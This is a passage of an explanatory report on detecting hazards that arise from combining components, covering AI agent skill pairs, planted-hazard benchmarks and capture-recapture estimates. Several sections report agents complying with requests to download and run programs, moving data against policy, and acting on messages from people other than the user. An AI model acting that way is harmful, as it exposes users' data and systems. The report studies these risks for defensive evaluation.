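| Collect system information, send data out | 2,968 | 3 | 445 |
| Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 | 529 |
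| Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 | 256 |
| Send data out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 | 80 |
| Use credentials, send data out, start programs | 779 | 2 | 78 |
| Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 | 3 |

The last column is the product of the other two and adds up to about 14,350, or 18.2% of all hits. Sampling error alone gives an interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. The most common combination, in which one skill reads files and the other sends data out, was also one of the least reliable. The auditor upheld only two of its 20 sampled hits, perhaps because the program was so poor at recognising file reading. These 20 verdicts affect the total most, and upholding one more would have raised the overall figure by about two percentage points.

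The audit also shows how well two current language models judged possible interaction hazards when given both documents and the danger to consider. The auditor found 39 of the 200 hits real. Sonnet called 21 real, and the auditor agreed with 19 of them, for a recall of 49% and a precision of 90%. GPT-5.5 called 52 real, and the auditor agreed with 36, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 69%.

The models' scores are probably too high. The two models agreed on 159 hits, and the auditor never overruled them on those. The auditor had seen their answers and may have been influenced by them, though both models could have been right every time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say a second person should have judged the hits independently.

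### Why the share of risky pairs is lower

The 18.2% is a share of hits, and most pairs produced no hits. Applying it to the 78,878 hits gives an estimated 14,356 real ones. Every risky pair has at least one real hit, so if that estimate is right, at most 14,356 of the 211,575 pairs, or about 6.8%, are risky.

Wang and colleagues estimated the number of risky pairs by assuming that the hits for any one pair are either all real or all false. Under that assumption, 18.2% of the flagged pairs are risky. Since 22.25% of all pairs were flagged, 4.05% of all pairs are risky (interval 2.52% to 6.10%), or about 8,600 pairs.

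The true share could be lower still, because a single danger can be counted as three hits. Any pair that matches the combination of credentials, files and sending data out also matches the two shorter combinations within it. If all real hits came in threes, there would be about 4,800 risky pairs, or 2.3%.

Even so, a few percent of pairs adds up quickly as a user installs more skills. Ten skills make 45 pairs. If a user picked ten of the 651 skills at random, the program would flag about ten pairs, and about two would be risky at the 4.05% rate. Someone would have to read all ten warnings to find those two. People don't choose skills at random, so the actual numbers could differ.

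Nobody audited the 164,500 pairs that the program did not flag. The figures therefore estimate the rule's precision but not its recall, and the share of risky pairs could be higher if the program missed capabilities that a skill had.

### Models complied most with no skills installed

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use the means of causing harm that a risky pair provides. For the main trials they chose the combination that lets an agent download a program from the internet, save it and run it, and asked models outright to do this. In a set of nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the whole sequence of commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in the other, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies each complied fully in between one and all nine trials.

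The researchers then kept the request the same and changed only the skills in the prompt. They ran the six models from other companies three times in each condition, for 18 runs per row.

| Skills in the prompt | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
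| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills installed, and they complied no more often with the risky pair than with an unrelated pair. The trials therefore don't show that combining the risky skills makes harm more likely. Wang and colleagues accept this, and conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can do, while the model determines whether it will. The results don't contradict their claim that the pair creates a new ability.

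The control has limits too. Its models had no tools and could only write replies, so it could not show whether lacking a capability would have stopped them. It also left out Haiku, the Claude model that had complied most. The request named the harmful act, but combinations are arguably most worrying when an agent ends up causing harm during ordinary work.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. They built simulated environments in which the output of one skill feeds into the next, and counted a harm only if something in the environment changed. In one group of scenarios, a skill that could only search supplied the target for another that could act. The rate of harmful outcomes was close to zero when the agent had either skill alone and 33.6% when it had both. In another group, an advisory note from one skill influenced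 a later decision about whether to approve a request, and risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

Here the combination did make a difference, probably because the second skill needed something the first produced. But Xie and colleagues designed each scenario to contain a dangerous path, so their rates don't indicate how many pairs in a real registry have one. They express the risk of a path as *r* = *a* × *q*, where *a* is the chance that the agent takes the path and *q* is the chance of harm if it does. For example, if an agent takes a path one time in five and half of those runs cause harm, the risk is 10%. Wang and colleagues' scan of the registry shows only that a path may exist, so *a* and *q* remain unknown.

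*MCPHunt* (2026) measured how agents handled data when connected to several tool servers at once. Across five models, agents moved data where the policy did not allow it in 11.5% to 41.3% of cases. The type of path the data could take accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. In Wang and colleagues' trials, the model mattered far more than the skills, so the model's influence seems to vary with the task. Warnings in the prompt reduced the rate to as low as 0.3%, though the effect differed between models.

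### What a prepared list can and cannot find

The pair check identified dangers that neither skill's document mentions. Neither the file reader's document nor the network skill's document has to mention what the other skill does. The link between them came from the researchers' list, much as recognizing the chlorine hazard in the food factory requires some knowledge of chemistry. The check could find which pairs had a known type of problem, but it could not discover a new type.

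The check also misses anything outside the eight capabilities. For example, one skill might create duplicate calendar entries as reminders while another deletes duplicates from the same calendar. No forbidden combination describes that, so both would pass. The check would also miss the approval problem that Xie and colleagues studied, since a misleading note doesn't add a capability.

No list of this kind would have included the hazard on Mars Polar Lander, where a sensor reacted to a landing leg springing open and software stored the signal. A checker could have found it only if someone had already thought of the general pattern, such as one part emitting a brief false signal and another storing it. Such a pattern is easy to add after the accident, and it might catch the next case.

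Checking pairs also leaves out dangers that need three or more parts. The number of combinations grows quickly with size.

| Skills per combination | Combinations of 651 skills | Time at one minute each, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211,575 | 147 days |
| 3 | 45,770,725 | 87 years |
| 4 | 7,414,857,450 | 14,100 years |

Checking every triple is unnecessary, though, when the list of forbidden combinations is fixed. Wang and colleagues propose a checker that pools the capabilities of everything a user has installed with those of the new skill, then looks for forbidden combinations in the pool. It took under a millisecond per installation on their collection. The checker catches every instance of the ten combinations as long as the capability entries are right.

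With this list, checking triples would flag nothing that checking pairs misses. Three of the ten combinations involve three capabilities, but each contains a forbidden combination of two. At most two skills are needed to supply two capabilities, so every flagged set of individually safe skills must contain a flagged pair. The result would be different if the list banned credentials, file reading and sending data out only when all three occur together. Three skills with one of these capabilities each would then be unsafe as a set, even though every pair passed.

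The large numbers in the table are a problem for a human or machine reader looking for hazards that nobody has listed, because that reader can't reduce each document to eight entries without knowing which ones will matter. The lander's early shutdown depended on about five details spread over several records, so reading those records in pairs might not have been enough.

Another option is to make the combinations impossible by banning a single capability. If no skill can send data out, no group of these skills can either. When Wang and colleagues removed that capability from the scan, the share of pairs flagged fell from 22.25% to about 1.7%. But 70.5% of the skills could send data out, so a ban would disable most of the registry. The researchers suggest that the software running the agent could ask the user for confirmation when data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated one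 that uses the network.

### Android apps and pairs of drugs

Researchers had already checked Android apps in this way. According to Wang and colleagues, the tool COVERT (2015) introduced the analysis of permission leaks between apps, and MR-Droid (2017) extended the study of risky communication between apps to 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. Those apps could form about 72 million pairs, so MR-Droid presumably covered only pairs that could exchange messages.

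Connections between Android apps are easier to work out from documents than connections between skills. Each app has a manifest, a file that declares how other apps may contact it, and the operating system enforces those declarations the same way every time. Someone with two manifests can often tell whether one app can reach the other. With skills, whether data passes from one to the other depends on a language model's output, which can change with the wording of a request. The documents of two skills can therefore show that a transfer is possible, but not that it will happen.

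Medicine has far more recorded interactions to learn from. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict harmful interactions between drugs from information about each drug separately. Its dataset covers 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 pairs with a recorded interaction. In the hardest test, the training data included no interactions for either drug in a pair. This resembles having two component documents and no record of how the components behave together.

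The researchers separated the pairs by whether a database listed something the two drugs share. One drug might, for instance, block the enzyme that the body uses to break down the other, so that the second builds up in the blood. They also distinguished interactions that change the amount of a drug in the body from those that change its effect. A small language model, which they had trained on the interactions of other drugs, found these shares of the recorded interactions:

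| Type of interaction | Share of all recorded interactions | Found when both drugs were new |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the amount, shared link on record | 29.6% | 89% |
| Changes the amount, no shared link on record | 22.6% | 40% |
| Changes the effect, shared link on record | 3.8% | 93% |
| Changes the effect, no shared link on record | 43.9% | 62% |

The model did much better when the records contained a connecting fact, as in Swanson's chains from one medical literature to another. Two-thirds of the known interactions had no such fact on record, but the model still found around half of these, perhaps because it had learned which kinds of drug tend to interact.

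Some programs did not use the connecting fact even when they had it. When Liang and colleagues hid the shared enzyme or target from several programs that had received it, the predictions of some hardly changed. The trained language models, by contrast, responded strongly. Open models without the extra training did little better than chance.

That training is hard to reproduce for engineering documents, because few plants or skill registries have records of half a million confirmed interactions. The drug results are also better evidence of recall than of precision. The researchers used pairs without a recorded interaction as their examples of safe combinations, but nobody has shown that those pairs are safe, so some of the model's apparent false alarms could be interactions that doctors have not yet noticed.

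## How can one tell whether a system overview has found a new hazard?

The surest way is to hide a hazard in the documents of an invented system and check whether the overview identifies it from those documents. For a real system, nobody has a complete list of hazards, so engineers have to check each warning and estimate how many hazards everyone missed.

A warning counts as a new hazard if no component document states it, it depends on facts from at least two of them, and it is true of the system. "Pumps can overheat" may well be true, but a model could write it without reading the documents.

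No published benchmark appears to plant hazards across component documents, so anyone designing one would have to borrow methods from software testing and recent experiments with AI agents.

### Planting a hazard in two documents

The overheating pump can be used as a simple test. The test designer invents a plant, writes fifty ordinary documents for it, and puts the pump's 30-second limit in one and the controller's 60-second delay in another. The designer then makes altered copies of the document set.

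| Version of the file | What the designer changes | Correct overview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Warns of a fire whenever the tank runs low |
| Twin | The limit becomes 300 seconds | Gives no fire warning |
| No manual | Removes the pump manual | Asks how long the pump can run with its inlet closed |
| No specification | Removes the controller's specification | Asks what closes the inlet, and for how long |
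| Empty | Leaves only a one-line description of the plant | Gives only the general dangers of pumps |

Suppose a model reports the fire in nine out of ten runs with the complete file, and in seven out of ten with the twin, where the pump is safe. Most of its success with the complete file would then come from a general tendency to warn about pump fires.

Removing a document shows whether the model needed it. *XL-DocBench* screened its questions similarly, by checking whether the answer depended on each branch of the source documents. People then confirmed that the questions meant to span several files did so.

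In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested agents on matched versions of 618 tasks in a simulated set of apps. Each task had a version without hazards, versions with one hazard each, and a version with all of them. The hazards included a message in which somebody other than the user asked for a change to the task, and a payment that failed without any sign of whether the money had been sent. If an agent made a type of mistake only in the version with all the hazards, the researchers attributed it to an interaction between hazards. The average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% without hazards to 31.3% with all of them.

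Those agents had to withstand the hazards, not report them, but the same comparison works for system overviews. If the fire warning appears only when both documents are in the file, the model has inferred the hazard by combining them.

Lia and Dipta also checked that each planted hazard was fair. The agent had to be able to come across it, have some reason to act on it, and already have the information it needed to refuse. For the pump, an engineer would have to confirm that the complete version is dangerous, that the twin is safe, and that no third document removes the danger, such as a maintenance note about a cut-out that stops a hot motor. The other manuals should also contain time limits, most of them harmless, so that a single odd sentence doesn't reveal the answer.

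### Are planted hazards like real ones?

Software testers have long planted errors on purpose, a practice called *fault seeding*. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which someone adds 100 faults to a program and testers find 73 of them, along with 219 genuine ones. If the testers were equally good at finding both kinds, the 219 are also 73% of the genuine faults, so the program had 300 and 81 remain.

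The calculation is reliable only if planted faults resemble genuine ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites an argument by Musa and colleagues that seeded defects are much easier to find. For language models, the opposite may be true. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models and found that artificial security flaws were harder for them to repair than real ones, possibly because the models had seen the real flaws and their repairs during training. Repairing a flaw is also a different task from finding one, so it is unknown whether planted hazards would be easier or harder to find than genuine ones.

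The number of planted hazards also affects what share of them a model finds. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C programs that contained one each, but only 39% when each file contained nine. The models tended to report a few problems and stop. A test with one hazard per file may therefore overstate how well a model would do on a real facility with ten.

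A test designer can plant only the kinds of hazard that people already know about, so high recall on planted hazards shows that a model can find a known pattern in a new place. To test whether it can find patterns that nobody has described, a company could use its own unpublished near misses and give the model the documents as they stood before each incident.

### Systems that no model has read about

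Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Mars Polar Lander and the 737 MAX. If someone gave a model the lander's requirements and asked for hazards, it might name the early engine shutdown because the review board's report was in its training data.

Changing the names may not be enough. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes models that researchers deliberately contaminated with test material in other languages. One standard check for memorization tests whether a model can reproduce the answer choices when given the question. The contaminated models were worse at this than a clean model, so the check would have missed the contamination. A model could likewise recognise the lander even if its name and the wording were changed.

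*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) addresses the same problem in forecasting. The models gave answers close to 0 or 1 on some questions, which suggested they had already seen the outcomes, so the paper repeats its analysis on the 414 of 568 questions that appeared uncontaminated.

An invented plant avoids most of this if the designer doesn't publish the files, since later models may train on them. Giving a model the empty version of the file is a further check, because a model that names the planted hazard from one line of description did not get it from the documents.

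### Deciding whether a warning is the right one

A vague warning can match almost anything. In one *SAFARI* case, the engineers' reference described a car that accelerates unexpectedly on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's answer had the car accelerate on a straight road and hit the vehicle ahead. It got the malfunction and the collision right but omitted the slope and the distance, which affect whether a driver could prevent the crash. For the pump, "the pump may overheat if the valves are operated incorrectly" should get little credit. Full credit should require the 30 seconds, the 60 seconds and the event that connects them.

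The scorer can also ask the model for its evidence. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* requires a model to answer yes or no and to identify the exact sentences that conflict. A correct warning that cites the wrong sentences is probably a guess.

When a necessary fact is missing, a good answer is to ask for it. *PReMind* (2026) tests how assistants use remembered facts about a person when they respond to hazards in images. When the relevant fact is absent, the test gives credit for stating uncertainty or asking a question, but none for using a similar-looking fact about something else. In the plant, the equivalent mistake would be to take the time limit from another pump's manual.

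Someone also has to check the warnings that match no planted hazard, because some will be real. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) checked 50 top-ranked reports by hand. Of these, 23 matched known vulnerabilities, and another 14 were real but not on the list. Counting only the matches would have put precision at 46% instead of 74%. In a hazard test, an unplanted hazard should show up in both the complete file and the twin.

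Models can do some of the scoring. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), two model judges assessed whether each of 2,143 reports had found the known bug, and they agreed on 96.9% of them. The researchers checked 25 of the shared verdicts and agreed with all of them. The paper measures how many planted targets an agent finds, how often the first report on its list is the right one, and how many reports someone must read, which may determine whether anyone uses a system overview.

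### How many of the warnings are false

Suppose a plant has 100 components, which make 4,950 pairs, and ten of those pairs are hazardous. A model that flags 80% of the hazardous pairs and 2% of the 4,940 harmless ones reports eight real hazards and about 99 false ones, so its precision is 8/107, or about 7.5%.

Precision is *rH* / (*rH* + *f*(*N* − *H*)), where *N* is the number of pairs, *H* the number of hazardous pairs, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless pairs that the model flags. Reducing *f* increases precision much more than improving recall does, since even 100% recall would raise precision only to 9.2%.

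| Harmless pairs flagged | False warnings | Precision, with eight real hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 7.5% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 24% |
| 0.16% | 8 | 50% |
| 0.02% | 1 | 89% |

Precision is lower in larger systems because the number of component pairs grows faster than the number of components. With 200 components and 20 hazards, the same model would report 16 real hazards and about 398 false ones, a precision of 3.9%.

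A list of warnings with a precision of 7.5% may still be useful. Checking pairs at random would find a hazard about once in 495 tries, so hazards are 37 times more common in the model's list. At an hour per warning, one engineer could check the whole list in under three weeks, but may stop reading carefully after thirty false warnings. The skill audit had the same problem, since about four in five of the rule's matches were false.

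*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works on a real text, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In one of the conflicts it found, one rule forbids the model to change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires working code. A user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model only to add comments and to return nothing but the code. No answer can satisfy both rules, although each is reasonable on its own.

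The researchers divided the document into 405 rules, sorted related ones into 32 groups and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts in each group five times. With a plain request, it reported 221 conflicts, of which two human reviewers upheld three. Only rules with the same level of authority can conflict, which leaves 27,589 possible pairs. The 218 false reports amount to about 0.8% of those pairs but nearly 99% of the reports.

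The researchers then required the model to describe a concrete situation for each conflict, explain why both rules applied and why no single answer could satisfy them, and show that the surrounding text did not settle the matter. The number of reported conflicts fell to 13, of which the reviewers upheld five. Precision rose from 1.4% to 38.5%, and the number of real conflicts found also rose. The method's recall is unknown because nobody planted conflicts in the document, so its true number of conflicts is unknown. The test also covered only one document. But a hazard between two components has much the same structure as a conflict between two rules, and the same three requirements would suit it.

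Another way to narrow a list of possible hazards is to run the model several times and see which ones recur. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a company that sells security software, scanned the same code five times with each model. About 85% of the known vulnerabilities that the models found appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of their other reports. The known vulnerabilities came from Snyk's own scanner, so some of the other reports may also have been real vulnerabilities.

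Having people work with a model also helps. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Nobody can calculate recall directly on a real plant, but the overlap between two reviewers' findings can help estimate it. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real hazards and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's hazards. If that reviewer also found half of all the hazards, the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different hazards, so five would remain unfound.

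The estimate of 38 hazards for the car braking system came from *capture–recapture*, a method from biology. It multiplies the numbers of hazards found by the two searches and divides by the number found by both. The method requires the searches to be independent and, as Briand and colleagues explain, every hazard to be equally easy to find.

False warnings also distort the estimate. If five hazards on each list were false, and none of the false ones appeared on both lists, the lists would contain 15 and ten real hazards, with all ten on the shorter list also on the longer one. The formula would then give a total of 15 hazards, with none left to find. Engineers need to check the lists for false warnings before they count the overlap.

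The assumption that all hazards are equally hard to find can fail even when reviewers don't confer. Suppose there are 50 hazards, 20 easy and 30 hard, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 21 and they share 16.5, so together they find 25.5. The formula gives a total of about 27, which would mean they missed one or two, but they actually missed 24.5.

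Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on requirements documents with known defects that software professionals at NASA had inspected. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could seriously underestimate the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and propose a correction based on past experience. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with disease registers. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that with only two sources, nobody can test directly whether they are independent, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three.

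Two language models are probably worse than two people in this respect, because they have read many of the same texts and so are likely to find the same hazards easy to spot. An experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) allows a check, because it used a known total of 150 errors, planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Capture–recapture gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in all, which would leave 17 unfound, but the two models had missed 65.

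Two reviews by Claude together found only 64 errors, and the formula would have put the total below 80. Reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Adding a different model helped, though perhaps only because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. One review by each model was not significantly better than two by GPT-5.4. Song is the sole author, a program matched findings to errors without a manual check, and the errors were not hazards between components. The estimates would have to be very wrong in the other direction for two models to be a safe basis for the formula.

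Agreement between models is also weak evidence that a warning is true. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models, and models from the same company, shared more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. These results concern wrong answers, not missed hazards, but a team that accepts any warning two models share would also accept their shared mistakes.

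A better set of reviewers would include a model and people with different backgrounds, such as a maintenance engineer, an operator and an analyst who uses STPA. If together they find only half of a set of planted hazards, a capture–recapture estimate that no hazards are left to find is not believable.

### Recording what each part assumes and guarantees

How people write the component documents affects what an overview can find. In *contract-based design*, engineers give each part a contract that states its *assumptions*, which are what it needs from its surroundings, and its *guarantees*, which are what it delivers if those assumptions hold. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) writes a contract as a pair (*a*, *g*), which a part fulfils if *g* holds whenever *a* does (*a* → *g*).

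The pump's contract would include the assumption that the inlet is never closed for more than 30 seconds while the motor runs. The controller's contract would guarantee that the pump stops within 60 seconds of the valve closing. Before installing anything, engineers can check whether the guarantee of one part implies the assumption of the next. *Model-Driven Data Contracts for Digital Twin Services* (2026) describes this kind of check for services that exchange data. Here the check fails because the controller's guarantee allows the pump to run for up to 60 seconds with the inlet closed, which is longer than the 30 seconds in the pump's contract.

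*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) points out that a component's guarantees no longer apply once something breaks one of its assumptions, so the pump maker has kept its contract even if the motor then burns out. The paper also explains how a hazard can enter when engineers commission a missing part. If they ask only for a controller that stops the tank from running dry, they leave out what the pump needs from it. A complete requirement also includes the assumptions of the parts already in place.

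Contracts also reduce the search. If 100 components have five assumptions each, a reviewer has to find which component guarantees each of the 500 assumptions, instead of comparing 4,950 pairs of components. Any assumption that no component guarantees is itself a finding.

Contracts can also organise the safety argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. For a complex system, it can become too large to maintain. McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems. Their paper *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) proposes dividing the argument into modules that specialists can write without knowing the theory of contracts. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), each module justifies one contract or one step in refining a contract.

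These claims rest on mathematical reasoning and industry experience. None of these works counts the hazards engineers found with and without contracts. The nearest evidence comes from software, where the code-auditing study described above had a model infer programmers' assumptions and then look for ways to violate them. To find all 39 vulnerabilities that the method could detect, a person would have to read at most 310 reports, about 30% fewer than with a more direct request.

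A contract contains only the assumptions that somebody noticed. On Mars Polar Lander, the software was safe only if a sensor never read "on" twice in a row before the leg touched the ground. Nobody wrote that down, and the programmers may not have known they were relying on it. Boeing, by contrast, recorded its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. A contract would have let a reviewer see that assumption and ask who guaranteed it, but it would not have corrected the four-second figure.

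### Writing the overview

Starting from losses, as STPA does, narrows the search to hazards that could cause them. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues links each hazard to the losses it could cause. When the tool analysed itself, it listed broken links as a hazard, because without the links reviewers could not see gaps in coverage or entries without a justification. The comparisons of STPA with older methods offer some support for starting from losses, but no experiment has tested this approach on overviews that a model wrote from component documents.

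Better evidence supports returning to the original texts, which staged summarizing makes impossible once the details are gone. In the study of OpenAI's Model Spec, a common error was to report a conflict between two passages and miss an exception close by. One false report claimed that a permission to transform text conflicted with a ban on certain content, although the permission stated that it still applied in such cases. Access to the whole document did not prevent false reports. Reviewers rejected all 16 conflicts that Claude reported when given the full text, and upheld none of the nine reported by an agent that could search it. The model did best when given small groups of related rules with their surrounding text and explicitly told to check whether that text removed the problem. An overview program could work the same way, using summaries to suggest which parts might interact and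 the source passages to test each suggestion.

The overview should also list the questions that the documents leave open. For the hypothetical plants North and South, whose files are identical, the most useful sentence a model could write is "Do the main and backup pumps share a power supply?" The list should be ordered and limited in length, and it should give the person or record that could answer each question. No one has tested whether engineers find more hazards with such a list than with an ordinary summary.

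People can confirm or reject only some warnings by reading alone. In *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026), a model wrote reports of possible bugs, and people judged the highest-ranked ones. They confirmed 37.7% and rejected 15.4%. The other 46.9% looked plausible but needed further investigation, which in some cases meant running the code.

Engineers can test the pump warning cheaply by disconnecting the motor, triggering the low-tank alarm, and measuring the time between the valve closing and the stop command. Where a real test would be dangerous or expensive, a simulation can show whether the sequence leads to harm. But a simulation built from the component documents has the same gaps as the documents. For example, whoever simulates the plant at North has to decide whether to model one switchboard or two, and the result will reflect that choice whether or not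 it is correct.

A physical test can mislead in the same way, as the leg deployment with miswired sensors did on Mars Polar Lander.
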